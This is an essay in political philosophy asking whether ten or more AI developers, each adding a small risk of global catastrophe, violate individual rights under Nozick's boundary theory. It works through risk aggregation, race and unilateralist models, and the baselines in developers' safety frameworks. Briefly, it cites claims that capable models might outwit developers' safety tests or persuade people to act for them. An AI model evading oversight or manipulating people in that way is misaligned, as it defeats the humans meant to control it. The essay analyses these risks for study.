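# Small Risks from Many AI Developers and Individual Rights

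## Rights as boundaries and the problem of many small risks

Many theories in political philosophy hold that individuals have moral rights, which limit what others may do to them. Some of these theories treat this limit as a boundary around a person's body, property and liberty that others may not cross without permission. Whether an act wrongs someone then depends on whether it crosses that boundary. This idea fits theft and assault, which usually involve one wrongdoer, one victim and one act. It fits risk less well, and it fits worst when many people each add a little to the same risk.

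AI development could be a case of this kind. Suppose several companies build ever more capable AI systems, and each company's work carries a small chance of catastrophe. Each chance might be small enough for a boundary theory to permit, even though the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is far too large. Does any single developer then violate anyone's rights? If none does, may anyone use force to limit the total risk without giving up the idea that rights belong to individuals, who answer for their own acts?

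The best-known form of the boundary picture comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he made respect for individual rights the key standard for assessing state action. He concluded that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects only life, liberty, property and contract. Philosophers call this position libertarian.

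### Boundaries, crossings and side constraints

Nozick begins by asking why there should be a state at all. To answer, he borrows from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke the idea of a state of nature, a situation without government in which people still have moral rights. In Locke's version, nobody ought to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions, and people may defend themselves and others against anyone who does. Since a government acts through people, what people may do to one another limits what they may do through a government. Whether a regulator may close an AI laboratory therefore depends on whether the laboratory's neighbours would have the right to close it if there were no regulator.

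On this picture, each person's rights set a boundary around an area of moral space, and an act crosses that boundary if it enters the area without the person's consent. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, but only the attacker crosses a boundary, because the patient has consented to the surgery. Locke denied that a person could permit others to kill him, whereas Nozick thinks a person may permit others to do anything to him, unless he owes a third party a duty to refuse. Consent is little help in justifying a danger to everyone alive, however, because no developer could get permission from all of humanity.

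Nozick separates boundary crossings that nobody may make from those that people may make if they compensate the person whose boundary they cross. According to his fear argument, a community may ban some crossings, such as assault, even when the attacker would fully compensate the victim, because allowing them with compensation would leave people generally afraid, and nobody would compensate those who feared an attack that never came. Under his principle of compensation, people who forbid others to do things that only might cause harm must compensate them for the disadvantages of the ban.

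The rights work as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent more violations by others. One could instead treat rights as a goal and try to minimise the number of violations in society. Somebody with that goal might punish a man he knows to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise do worse. A side constraint forbids this. Nozick's reason is that a person may undergo pain at the dentist's for his own later good, but there is no social entity that makes sacrifices in this way. There are only separate people, and the innocent man gets nothing from the lives his punishment saves. The Fraser Institute's introductory book *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes a person's rights as the other side of the constraints on everyone else.

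Side constraints protect AI developers too. If a laboratory has violated nobody's rights, no one is entitled to close it merely because doing so would make the world safer. A theorist who treated safety as a goal would not find small risks puzzling, because he would compare the burden of each restriction with the danger it removed.

### Three claims of individualism

People who call such a theory individualist may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse but differ in important ways.

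One is that only individuals hold rights. Humanity has no right against extinction beyond each person's right to life, so a complaint against AI developers has to be a particular person's complaint. This requirement is easy to meet when the danger is to everyone, because many people can then complain.

Another claim, about wrongdoing, is that whether a violation has occurred depends on one agent's acts at a time. Joshua Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick, calls a version of this claim the independence principle. It permits force against an act only if the act would be serious enough to warrant force when considered in isolation, in a state of nature without institutions. Considering an act in isolation means setting aside what other people are doing independently. Rabinowitz counts two people as acting independently unless they have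 agreed to coordinate, even if one of them acts as he does because of what the other is doing. Companies that race one another would thus count as independent unless they had signed a joint plan. Nozick does not state the principle in these words. Rabinowitz infers it from how Nozick handles risky acts, and does not claim that Nozick held it on every subject.

The remaining claim is that a group may enforce only what its members could enforce alone. Nozick makes it near the start of his fifth chapter, while discussing protective associations, the organisations that people in a state of nature might form or hire to enforce their rights. He writes that an association's legitimate powers are merely the sum of the rights that its members or clients transfer to it. "No new rights and powers arise", and each right of the association is "decomposable without residue" into rights that individuals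 held before. He allows that a group may do something no single member could do, as long as each part of the joint act is something that one member or another had a right to do. If one landowner may shut the north gate of a lane and another the south gate, together they may close the lane. But he denies that a group gains powers from its numbers. In his view, nobody has a right to do something provided that 51 or 85 percent of the others agree, which is the kind of right that would give a majority such a power.

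Rabinowitz calls a version of this claim the force principle: any principle that permits an agent of the state to use force must be one that a person acting alone in the state of nature could also invoke. He uses an example to show that this differs from the independence principle. He imagines that each person has a right not to face a risk of harm above some set level, and a right to make and enforce whatever rules are needed to keep other people's combined risks below it. A lone individual could hold and enforce these rights, so they satisfy the force principle. But the rules would stop some acts that are harmless enough in isolation, so the rights fail the independence principle. Someone who accepted these rights could still believe that only individuals hold rights and that groups have no powers of their own, so an argument for limiting total risk need not be an argument against individualism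 as a whole.

### Ten developers

Few defenders of boundary theories want to treat every risk, however small, as a violation, though doing so might avoid the whole difficulty. David Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, points out that flying a plane over somebody's house imposes a minor risk without consent, and that driving, manufacturing and perhaps most uses of fire put pollutants on other people's skin. If rights forbade all such crossings as strongly as they forbid assault, much of the world's economy would have to shut down and people would have very little liberty. A common remedy is a threshold view, on which imposing a risk violates a right only if its probability, or its expected harm, reaches a set level. Where to set that level is a hard question, but the puzzle has the same structure at any level, so an example can stipulate one.

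Suppose ten AI developers each do work that carries a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The risks are statistically independent, so whether one developer causes the catastrophe has no bearing on whether another's work would have. Suppose also that imposing a risk of death of 1% or more on a person violates that person's rights, and that imposing a smaller risk does not. These numbers are stipulations, not estimates of any actual developer's risk, and the 1% threshold has no special authority.

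Each developer has a 0.995 chance of causing no catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times, and the total risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens, is what remains:

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

Because the catastrophe kills everyone, 4.9% is also each person's own chance of dying in it. That is nearly five times the 1% level at which a risk violates a right. A developer's increment is how much its conduct raises the probability of catastrophe, given what the others do, and no developer's increment comes near 1%. Nine developers create a total risk of about 4.4%, so the tenth adds a little under half a percentage point, whichever developer is counted as the tenth. Two developers would create a total risk just below 1%, and three about 1.5%. If each developer must either continue as it is or stop, eight of the ten would therefore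 have to stop to bring the total below 1%.

### The argument

The example has the structure of what Rabinowitz calls the problem of cumulative risk. Many people's acts together expose somebody to a risk so great that it would be permissible to prevent any single person from imposing it, while none of the acts is serious enough, taken by itself, to justify interference. Set out in steps, the difficulty for a boundary theory is this:

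1. No developer's increment, taken alone, violates anyone's right.
2. Whether there is a violation depends on one agent's acts at a time.
3. Without the agent's consent, people may use force to stop an act only if the act violates a right.
4. Therefore nobody may use force to stop any of the ten developers.
5. Yet it seems that people may use force to stop a 4.9% risk of death to themselves.

Step (1) follows from the stipulated threshold, and step (2) is the individualist claim about wrongdoing. A note by Nozick supports step (3). He remarks that making other people worse off is not enough to justify banning an act, and that the question of a ban arises only if the act crosses the boundary of their rights. The word "nobody" in step (4) depends on the force principle. If groups have only the rights of their members, and private citizens may not break into a laboratory and switch off the machines,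 then a government may not do so either, even if a reader would make an exception for governments.

A comparison supports (5). If a single developer had imposed the whole 4.9% risk, it would have violated everyone's rights, and anyone would have been entitled to stop it. People face the same chance of death when ten developers impose that risk between them. Nozick reasons similarly about a case in which many people each enforce justice privately by unreliable methods, so that the probabilities of wrongful punishment add up to a danger for all. He writes that others would then be entitled to band together and prohibit the totality. A few lines later, he asks who could choose which of these people may carry on, and he answers that no person or group has the right to choose. He thus comes close to asserting both (5) and (4). These conflict because the total risk consists only of what the ten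 developers do, so whoever stops it has to stop, or at least restrain, some of them.

So we must reject at least one of these claims. Theorists who reject (1) will say that a 0.5% risk of killing everyone already violates rights. They may set a lower threshold, let the threshold fall as the harm gets worse, or consider how many people a developer endangers as well as the risk to each. This preserves the rest of individualism, but they must then explain why the same reasoning does not forbid driving and flying.

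Rejecting (2) means considering the developers together. Perhaps each wrongs the people at risk by contributing to a total risk that is too high, or the ten jointly violate rights although none would do so alone. Anyone who rejects (2) then has to explain how the total risk makes an individual developer blameworthy and liable to have force used against it.

Those who reject (3) hold that force can be legitimate where nobody has violated a right. They may think that developers who benefit from the restraint of others owe the same restraint in return, or that a common authority may set limits that no individual could, in which case they give up the force principle too. Nozick leaves two small openings for such force. He permits defensive force against an innocent threat, such as a man thrown down a well who will crush the person at the bottom. But the falling man is certain to kill, while a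 developer in the example has a 0.5% chance of doing so. Nozick also leaves open whether side constraints give way when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror". The death of everyone is surely such a horror, but he does not say whether a 4.9% chance of it is enough.

One could also accept (4) and conclude that (5), natural as it seems, is false. Rabinowitz thinks Nozick's principles lead to this conclusion. On his reading, the cumulative risk is an inconvenience of life without a state. It gives people a reason to set up an authority by contract, but the authority's rules bind only those who have agreed to them. A developer that refuses to sign is not bound by them, and other people may restrain it only if the risk from its own work alone is large enough to justify restraint.

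## How the risks from separate AI developers add up

The 4.9% total in the ten-developer example depends on the risks being statistically independent. If they aren't, ten risks of 0.5% can produce very different totals, and the effect of one developer's withdrawal also changes. That effect matters as much as the total because each agent is judged separately under an individualist theory.

### Ten risks of 0.5%, combined

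When each developer could cause the catastrophe alone, the total risk is at least 0.5%, the largest single risk, and at most 5%, the sum of the risks. If the risks are independent, the total is near the top of this range, because two developers would rarely both be on course to cause the catastrophe. The total falls as the risks overlap more.

The risks overlap completely if they have one shared cause. Suppose all ten developers train their systems by the same method, and the only danger is a 0.5% chance that the method has a hidden flaw. Then either all ten would cause the catastrophe or none would, so the total risk is 0.5%. Nine of them could withdraw without lowering it, so each developer adds no risk, given what the others do. But the puzzle does not arise in this case, because the total is the same as the risk each developer would impose alone. If the chance of a flaw were 2%, each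 developer would exceed the 1% threshold on its own. The risks from real developers are presumably partly shared and partly independent. If about half of each developer's 0.5% came from a shared flaw and half from its own independent mistakes, the total would be about 2.7%.

In other cases no developer could cause the harm alone. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term accumulative harm for a harm that many people's acts produce when no single act is enough. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of its system, and that humanity would survive one such loss but not two. The chance that at least two lose control is about 0.11%, and one developer's withdrawal lowers it by about 0.02 percentage points. Or suppose that society can absorb the disruption from seven developers' systems, but that eight or more bring a 4.9% risk of collapse. The effect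 of one developer's withdrawal then depends on how many others are operating. If there are ten developers, a single withdrawal makes no difference, but if there are exactly eight, it removes the whole 4.9% risk.

Suppose again that the risks are independent, and that one developer withdraws. If nobody fills the gap, the total risk falls by about 0.48 percentage points. If a new company hires the staff, takes over the customers and runs the same 0.5% risk, the total stays the same. The replacement argument relies on this second case to claim that a developer's restraint changes nothing, because another would do the same work. (Whether that would excuse the developer is a separate, moral question.) The argument holds only if replacement is certain and complete. If the chance of replacement were only 50%, withdrawing would still lower the total by 0.24 points on average. But if the replacement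 were careless and ran a 1% risk, withdrawing would raise the total to 5.4%.

Competition can also make the existing developers more dangerous. Suppose each developer's risk is 0.05% multiplied by the number of developers, because every new rival leads the rest to hurry. Ten developers then run a risk of 0.5% each, and the total is 4.9% as before. But if one leaves, the other nine slow down, and their risk falls to 0.45% each. The total drops by 0.9 percentage points to about 4.0%, nearly twice the reduction there would be without racing.

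A developer's increment "given what the others do" is ambiguous, as replacement and racing show. If we hold the others' conduct fixed, the increment is 0.48 points in both cases. If we let them respond, it is zero under full replacement and 0.9 points under racing. A developer that counts rivals' reactions when they reduce its increment should also count them when they increase it. Under Rabinowitz's independence principle, neither kind of reaction would count unless the developers had agreed to coordinate.

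### One release after another

The example does not specify whether the 0.5% risk covers all of a company's work, one year of it or a single model. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), shows why this matters. It discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2% because he thinks humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them.

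Aaronson's 2% is for continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for OpenAI's GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of rival models such as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He writes that after "a few dozen releases" humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

If each release independently carries a 2% risk of extinction, extinction becomes more likely than not at the 35th release. The chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^n, which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35. A stricter limit on the risk per release only postpones that point, to the 69th release at 1% each and the 139th at 0.5%.

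This calculation assumes that each release brings a new risk. If people are instead unsure whether a whole family of models is dangerous, each release they survive is some evidence that it is not, so later releases add less risk. That evidence may apply only weakly to more capable models. Häggström attributes the lack of a disaster so far mostly to models not having been capable enough to fully challenge developers' safety tests.

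The number of developers is uncertain too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. If each carried an independent 0.5% risk, the total risk would be about 30%. Many of these programmes probably had no prospect of building anything so powerful, so this figure mainly shows how fast the total grows with the number of developers.

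### The race model

The racing figures above rest on an invented rule about how rivals respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derives the response from the competitors' incentives. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c − s* wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

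A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore

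1 − µ/(*en*) if µ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

Disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity (*e*) between them. It becomes less likely as µ rises, because skill then matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less. When µ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Setting *e* = 1 and µ = 9.51 with ten teams reproduces the running example. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.951, and the total risk is 4.9%. Each team has a one in ten chance of winning, so the chance that any particular team causes the disaster is 0.49%. If one team leaves, the risk falls to zero, because 9.51 is greater than 9 and none of the remaining teams gains by cutting corners on safety. Under a threshold view that considers only the risk from a team's own AI, all ten teams are acceptable, even though the departure of any one of them would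 eliminate the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams does not always increase the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With *e* = 1 and µ = 10, their formula gives a risk of about 1.3% for two teams, 0.5% for five and 9.1% for ten. If every team knows every capability, the leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind, and each extra team increases the risk. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

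In this model, unlike the running example, only the winner's safety matters, so at most one team can cause a disaster, and the race ends when somebody wins. Some later models let every firm contribute to a common danger over time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share a risk of disaster, and find that a low risk sustains perpetual racing while a high risk rules it out. If so, the risks that a threshold view is most likely to permit may also be the ones that give nobody a reason to slow down, though "low" in their model need not match any threshold of rights.

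Some behavioural evidence supports the mechanism. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Unlike players in a game, companies have regulators and reputations to consider, and they sometimes hold back while rivals continue. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused internal training and withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

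### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could produce too much risk even if none of them cared about winning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who can each take a step that would significantly affect the others. They assume that every agent wants only the common good and acts on its own judgement about whether the step is wise. Somebody then takes the step more often than is best, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

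Suppose ten developers can each release a model that would do more harm than good, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The developer that releases it will be one that has underestimated the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts with a similar effect at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference site, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

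The 40% figure holds only if one developer's mistake is enough to cause the harm and the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would go wrong together and the figure would be 5%. Where both assumptions hold, the unilateralist's curse is an awkward case for boundary theories, because every developer means well and reaches the right answer 95% of the time.

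Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone in such situations. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not clearly support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit. The objection matters for policy, but even if many lone actors in history did good, adding actors still raises the chance that somebody takes a harmful step by mistake.

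### How safety frameworks count risk

Several leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and when they will hold a model back. To estimate how much risk a model adds, a developer has to choose a baseline, which determines whether rivals' models count as part of the danger or as background risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assesses risk against a partly fixed baseline. One of its criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. The threshold for biological weapons compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from the tools of 2021. These comparisons leave rival AI models out of the baseline. If ten companies each released a model that could teach novices to make a known pathogen, all ten models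 would therefore cross the threshold. If the test counted only what a model *uniquely* enables, each company could point to the other nine, and none of the models would cross it.

Other parts of the same document use a baseline that depends on what other companies do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In a section on marginal risk, OpenAI also says it may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk in the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce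 the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework appeared.

These conditions are substantial, but the total risk can still rise even if every company adopts them. Suppose safeguards reduce each of the ten developers' independent risks from 0.5% to 0.1%, for a total of just under 1%. One developer then abandons its safeguards, which raises the total to 1.4%. The other nine relax theirs one after another, until each runs a 0.4% risk. Each is still more protective than the developer that abandoned its safeguards, and each relaxation adds only about 0.3 points to a baseline that already includes the earlier ones. If 0.3 points is not a "meaningful" increase, all nine have complied with the conditions, but the total has reached 4.0%.

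OpenAI does not quantify "meaningfully". It could measure the overall risk from a fixed starting point, and the nine steps would then count as a single rise of about three points. But that reading would restrain only OpenAI unless its competitors adopted it. A moving baseline hides even more when risks overlap. If the danger comes from one flaw that every model shares, the first release adds 0.5 points and each later one adds nothing, so only the first company has an increase to report.

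OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. This is broader than asking whether only that model could have enabled the harm, because a model can contribute materially to a harm that other models could also have assisted. But OpenAI still decides separately for each model whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lowest tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and similar weapons compare a model's help with publicly available resources. If those resources include rivals' freely available models, this part of the baseline rises whenever a rival publishes a more capable one. The next biological tier still uses 2021 as its baseline.

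The clause on marginal risk may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still applied the framework to the company's new model, Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. A rewrite probably would not solve the whole problem, because no company knows exactly what risks its rivals are running or can decide how much of the total risk each may use.

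### How large the increments are

There is no agreed estimate of how much risk any one developer adds. Häggström says there are no reliable estimates of the probability that releasing a new model will cause a catastrophe. OpenAI estimates the probability of some kinds of severe harm internally, but its published tiers describe what a model can do and give no percentages. The 0.5% in the running example is therefore an assumption, and the puzzle depends on it being roughly right.

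With ten equal and independent developers and a 1% threshold, the puzzle arises only if each developer's risk is between about 0.1% and 1%. If each risk is lower, the total stays under 1% and does not need to be limited, and if each is higher, every developer violates rights by itself.

Some people believe that the real risks are above the range. Häggström puts the current risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", and even a total of 10%, spread evenly over ten independent developers, would mean 1.05% each. He also holds that developers should show before release that the risk is small, and that they have failed to do so. Others think a catastrophe is far less likely. They often argue that AI systems without advanced robotics can only produce text. Häggström replies that companies already give these systems access to the internet, and that a system without robots could persuade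 people to act for it, although he grants that people can reasonably disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Someone who puts each developer's risk at one in a million gets a total of 0.001% from ten developers, so the combined risk gives them no reason to restrict any of the ten.

The developers' risks need not be equal either. Suppose one developer runs a 3% risk and the other nine run 0.2% each. Under the threshold view, the first developer's risk is impermissible, and people may stop that developer. But the other nine still produce a total risk of about 1.8%, though each is far below the threshold.

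## Nozick on many small risks, and the objection from selling the factories

Nozick himself raises the problem of many small risks in the "Risk" section of his fourth chapter. He imagines many people who each do something slightly dangerous, and asks how they could keep the total danger down without a government. He admits that he does not find an answer.

### Fear and danger

Nozick measures the danger by the fear it causes, as he does in his argument for banning assault. A single risky act may be so unlikely to harm someone that he doesn't worry about it, but he may still fear a large number of such acts. For example, he might not worry about one developer's 0.5% risk but fear a total risk of 4.9%.

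Nozick writes that if different people do the various acts, no one person is responsible for the resulting fear. We also can't easily say that any of them causes a distinguishable part of it. One act alone would frighten nobody, and people would probably be just as afraid if there were one act fewer.

This reasoning is more convincing about fear than about risk. People would probably be as frightened of nine developers as of ten. But if the risks are independent, the probability of catastrophe falls by 0.48 percentage points when any one developer withdraws, so each developer contributes a distinguishable part of the risk.

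Nozick also thinks a risky act can be stopped for reasons other than general fear. He imagines someone who enforces justice privately and decides who is guilty by consulting tea leaves. If this person did so only once every ten years, the public would not be afraid, but Nozick thinks surely others may still stop him. If danger can justify force where there is no general fear, it is not enough to show that no developer is responsible for the fear.

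The fear argument gives Nozick a reason to prohibit the whole collection of acts, but he thinks banning every one would be too strict, because some could continue without doing any harm. In the running example, two of the ten developers could carry on. He adds in a note that such a ban would cast "a very wide net", because it would cover any act that could belong to a frightening collection of similar acts. People could not light even one bonfire, because thousands of bonfires might burn down a city. A student training a small AI model at home might also be breaking the law.

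### Nobody to choose

Somebody therefore has to choose which acts may continue. Nozick considers taxing each act, which would presumably lead people to give up the acts they value least. He also considers having society decide which acts are valuable enough to allow. Running trains, for example, may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing him to play Russian roulette with one bullet and a suitably large number of chambers. A society might allow the trains and forbid the roulette because only the trains are valuable enough.

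A gun with one bullet in 200 chambers has a 0.5% chance of firing, the same as each developer's chance of killing everyone. Anyone who would forbid the gun but allow the developers needs a reason other than the size of the risk. If the reason is that AI development is more valuable, somebody has to make that judgement on behalf of everyone at risk.

Both methods need a central body, and the state of nature has none that is able or entitled to make these decisions. Better information would not entitle anyone to make them. Even an engineer who knew exactly which two developers it would be best to keep would have no more right to choose them than anyone else.

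Nozick suggests that the problem might shrink if an invisible-hand mechanism kept the total risk below the threshold. In such a mechanism, people pursuing their own aims together produce a result that none of them intended. In his explanation of the state, for example, people hire private associations to protect them, one association comes to dominate each territory, and something like a state exists although nobody set out to found one. For risk, he concedes that someone would still have to describe the precise mechanism and show how it could arise in a state of nature.

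Insurance is one possible mechanism. Suppose customers dealt only with insured developers, and premiums rose as the total risk increased. New developers would stop entering once the premiums exceeded the profits they expected, and nobody would have to decide how many developers there should be. But this would limit the total risk only to whatever level was profitable, which could be well above 1%. Insurance would not work at all against extinction, because nobody would survive to make a claim, so an insurer could sell the cover for almost nothing. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, self-interest even gives teams a reason to increase the risk, because a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions.

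### Pollution and group suits

A few pages later, in a note on pollution, Nozick comes closer to describing a mechanism. The note covers the dumping of bad effects on other people's property, including their houses, clothing and lungs. He thinks a society should allow a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, and that the best test is whether those who benefit would pay enough to compensate those who suffer. For example, if aircraft noise lowers the value of houses near an airport, the airline should compensate the owners and pass the cost on to its passengers. If the passengers would rather not fly than pay the higher fare, the noisy service should stop.

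Ordinary lawsuits can achieve this when each victim loses a lot. They fail when a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on every person in the United States. The total would have been more than $40 million in 1974, but nobody would sue over twenty cents. If many polluters do the same, each person's total loss may be large, but suing any one of them is still not worthwhile. Nozick concludes that the problem with pollution is the cost of enforcing property rights, rather than a defect in private property.

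Nozick suggests group suits as a remedy. Any law firm could sue a polluter on behalf of the public, pay a share of the proceeds to each person who claimed one, and keep the unclaimed shares. This would give law firms a reason to look for polluters. Nozick offers the scheme only to make it plausible that some arrangement could work. He also calls J. H. Dales's proposal to sell transferable rights to pollute elegant, but regrets that it requires a central decision about how much pollution there should be.

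Group suits do not require anyone to set the total amount of pollution. Each polluter would pay for the harm it did, and would stop if the harm cost more than the activity earned. If the associations that protect people's rights also ran courts, group suits could be the kind of invisible-hand mechanism that Nozick could not find for risk.

But group suits work because the polluters have already crossed people's boundaries. Even a little soot on a shirt is a crossing, just as stealing a penny violates the owner's rights in the natural-rights tradition. The victims of pollution already have claims and lack only a cheap way to enforce them. Under a threshold view of risk, a developer below the threshold has crossed nobody's boundary, so a lawyer who collected complaints from eight billion people would still have no violation to sue over.

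AI could cause harms of both kinds. If a developer's careless leak of personal data cost 100 million people a dollar each, the pollution note would fit well, and a group suit could recover the money. The risk of catastrophe is closer to the cases in the "Risk" section, because the harm has not happened yet and may never happen.

They could not wait for the catastrophe and sue afterwards. If everyone were dead, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. A developer could foresee this, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to be careful, though its staff would still want to live. Even if some people survived, the damage might cost far more than the developer owned, and the survivors could not collect the rest.

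Nozick recognises that death is hard to compensate. He suggests that a person could sell the right to any compensation owed if somebody killed him, and so benefit from it in advance. This works for ordinary deaths because the company that buys the right survives to collect the payment, but the right would be worthless if everyone died together.

Nozick also considers requiring people to compensate everyone they put at risk, even if no harm follows. A group suit could demand this payment before a catastrophe. If each of eight billion people would accept $100 for a 0.5% risk of death, which is surely too little, a developer would owe $800 billion. Many developers would have to stop. But Nozick finds such payments plausible where imposing the risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because it frightens people, and the puzzle assumes that imposing a 0.5% risk is not a boundary crossing. A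 suit in advance therefore helps only someone who denies that each developer's added risk is permissible on its own.

### Two associations across a lake

Rabinowitz argues that the difficulty comes from two principles he finds in Nozick's theory. In his summary, the force principle means that only individuals hold rights to use force. The independence principle, under which each act is considered in isolation, means, he says, that they hold those rights only against individuals.

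Rabinowitz changed his mind about how the force principle bears on total risk. In a 1977 article, published the year before his thesis, he argued that a right to be free from total risk above a set level would conflict with both principles. It would conflict with the force principle because nobody in a state of nature could reasonably claim to make and enforce laws for everyone else. It would also require a way to compare the social value of different risky acts, and Nozick appears to believe that no principled way exists.

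In the thesis, Rabinowitz holds that such a right conflicts only with the independence principle. He now argues that a person who makes a rule only to protect himself can plausibly claim to be the right person to make it.

Rabinowitz uses an example to show what the independence principle implies. Two protective associations have territories on opposite sides of a lake. The wind carries pollution from factories on one side to people on the other, endangering their health and frightening them. The people downwind may make the polluters pay for any actual damage, but Rabinowitz argues that Nozick can allow them nothing more. They may not close any factory, because none pollutes enough by itself to justify closing it, or charge any owner for their fear, because no single owner causes it.

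Rabinowitz thinks we are inclined to treat the association upwind as an individual with a duty to coordinate its members so that they do not together endanger the people across the lake. Nozick cannot say this, because the factory owners have not agreed to coordinate. They joined the association to protect their rights, which gave it no power over how they run their factories.

Suppose one country has ten AI developers and another has none. By the same reasoning, people in the second country could not demand that the first country limit the total risk. They would be worse off than the people by the lake, who can at least collect payment for damage.

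### One company becomes ten

Rabinowitz then imagines that one person owns a group of factories that together frighten the neighbours. He believes Nozick would count running them as a single activity, so the neighbours could tell the owner to reduce the risk or shut the factories down. The "Risk" section supports this reading, since Nozick says there that no one is responsible if *different* people do the various acts. But the owner sells each factory to a different buyer, who keeps it running. The neighbours face the same risk as before, but they can no longer do anything about it, because no factory is dangerous enough on its own.

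To adapt the example to AI, suppose a single company runs ten projects, each with an independent 0.5% risk of killing everyone. Its total risk is 4.9%, which exceeds the 1% threshold, so it violates everyone's rights and people may stop it. Nozick would presumably agree. In discussing preemptive attack, he says that a country could defend itself if another country were spinning a roulette wheel with a 0.025 chance of inflicting the damage of war on it.

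The company then spins off the projects as ten companies with different owners. The same researchers train the same systems on the same machines, and the total risk is still 4.9%. But each company imposes a risk of only 0.5%, so nobody may use force to stop any of them.

Five companies with two projects each would be enough, because two projects together carry a risk of 0.9975%, just under the threshold. If ten separate companies instead merged, shared their safety research and reduced the total risk from 4.9% to 3%, everyone would be safer. Yet people could now use force against the merged company, although they could not have used it against the ten separate ones.

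Nozick could remove this contrast by judging each project separately, even when one company runs them all. But then a company could run a hundred such projects, with a total risk of about 39%, without violating anyone's rights.

He could instead keep the contrast and argue that nobody loses a right when the company splits. Both before and after the split, each person has a right that no single agent impose a risk of 1% or more on them. Nobody ever had a right to a total risk below 1%. This answer is consistent, but it makes the right a strange one to care about. People presumably want a right against risk because they do not want to die, and the split does not change their chance of dying.

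### Evasion, the seller and consent

Nozick might say that the company split up only to evade the limit, and that people may disregard the split. This is a good answer if the split is a sham. If the old owner still directs all ten companies under a secret agreement, they are coordinating, and even the independence principle lets others judge them together. Nozick also considers motives elsewhere. If a neighbour plans to build an ugly structure only so that you will pay him not to, Nozick regards the deal as unproductive and limits what the neighbour may charge. The deal is productive if the neighbour really wants the structure. Someone could similarly refuse to recognise a sale whose only purpose is to divide up an impermissible risk.

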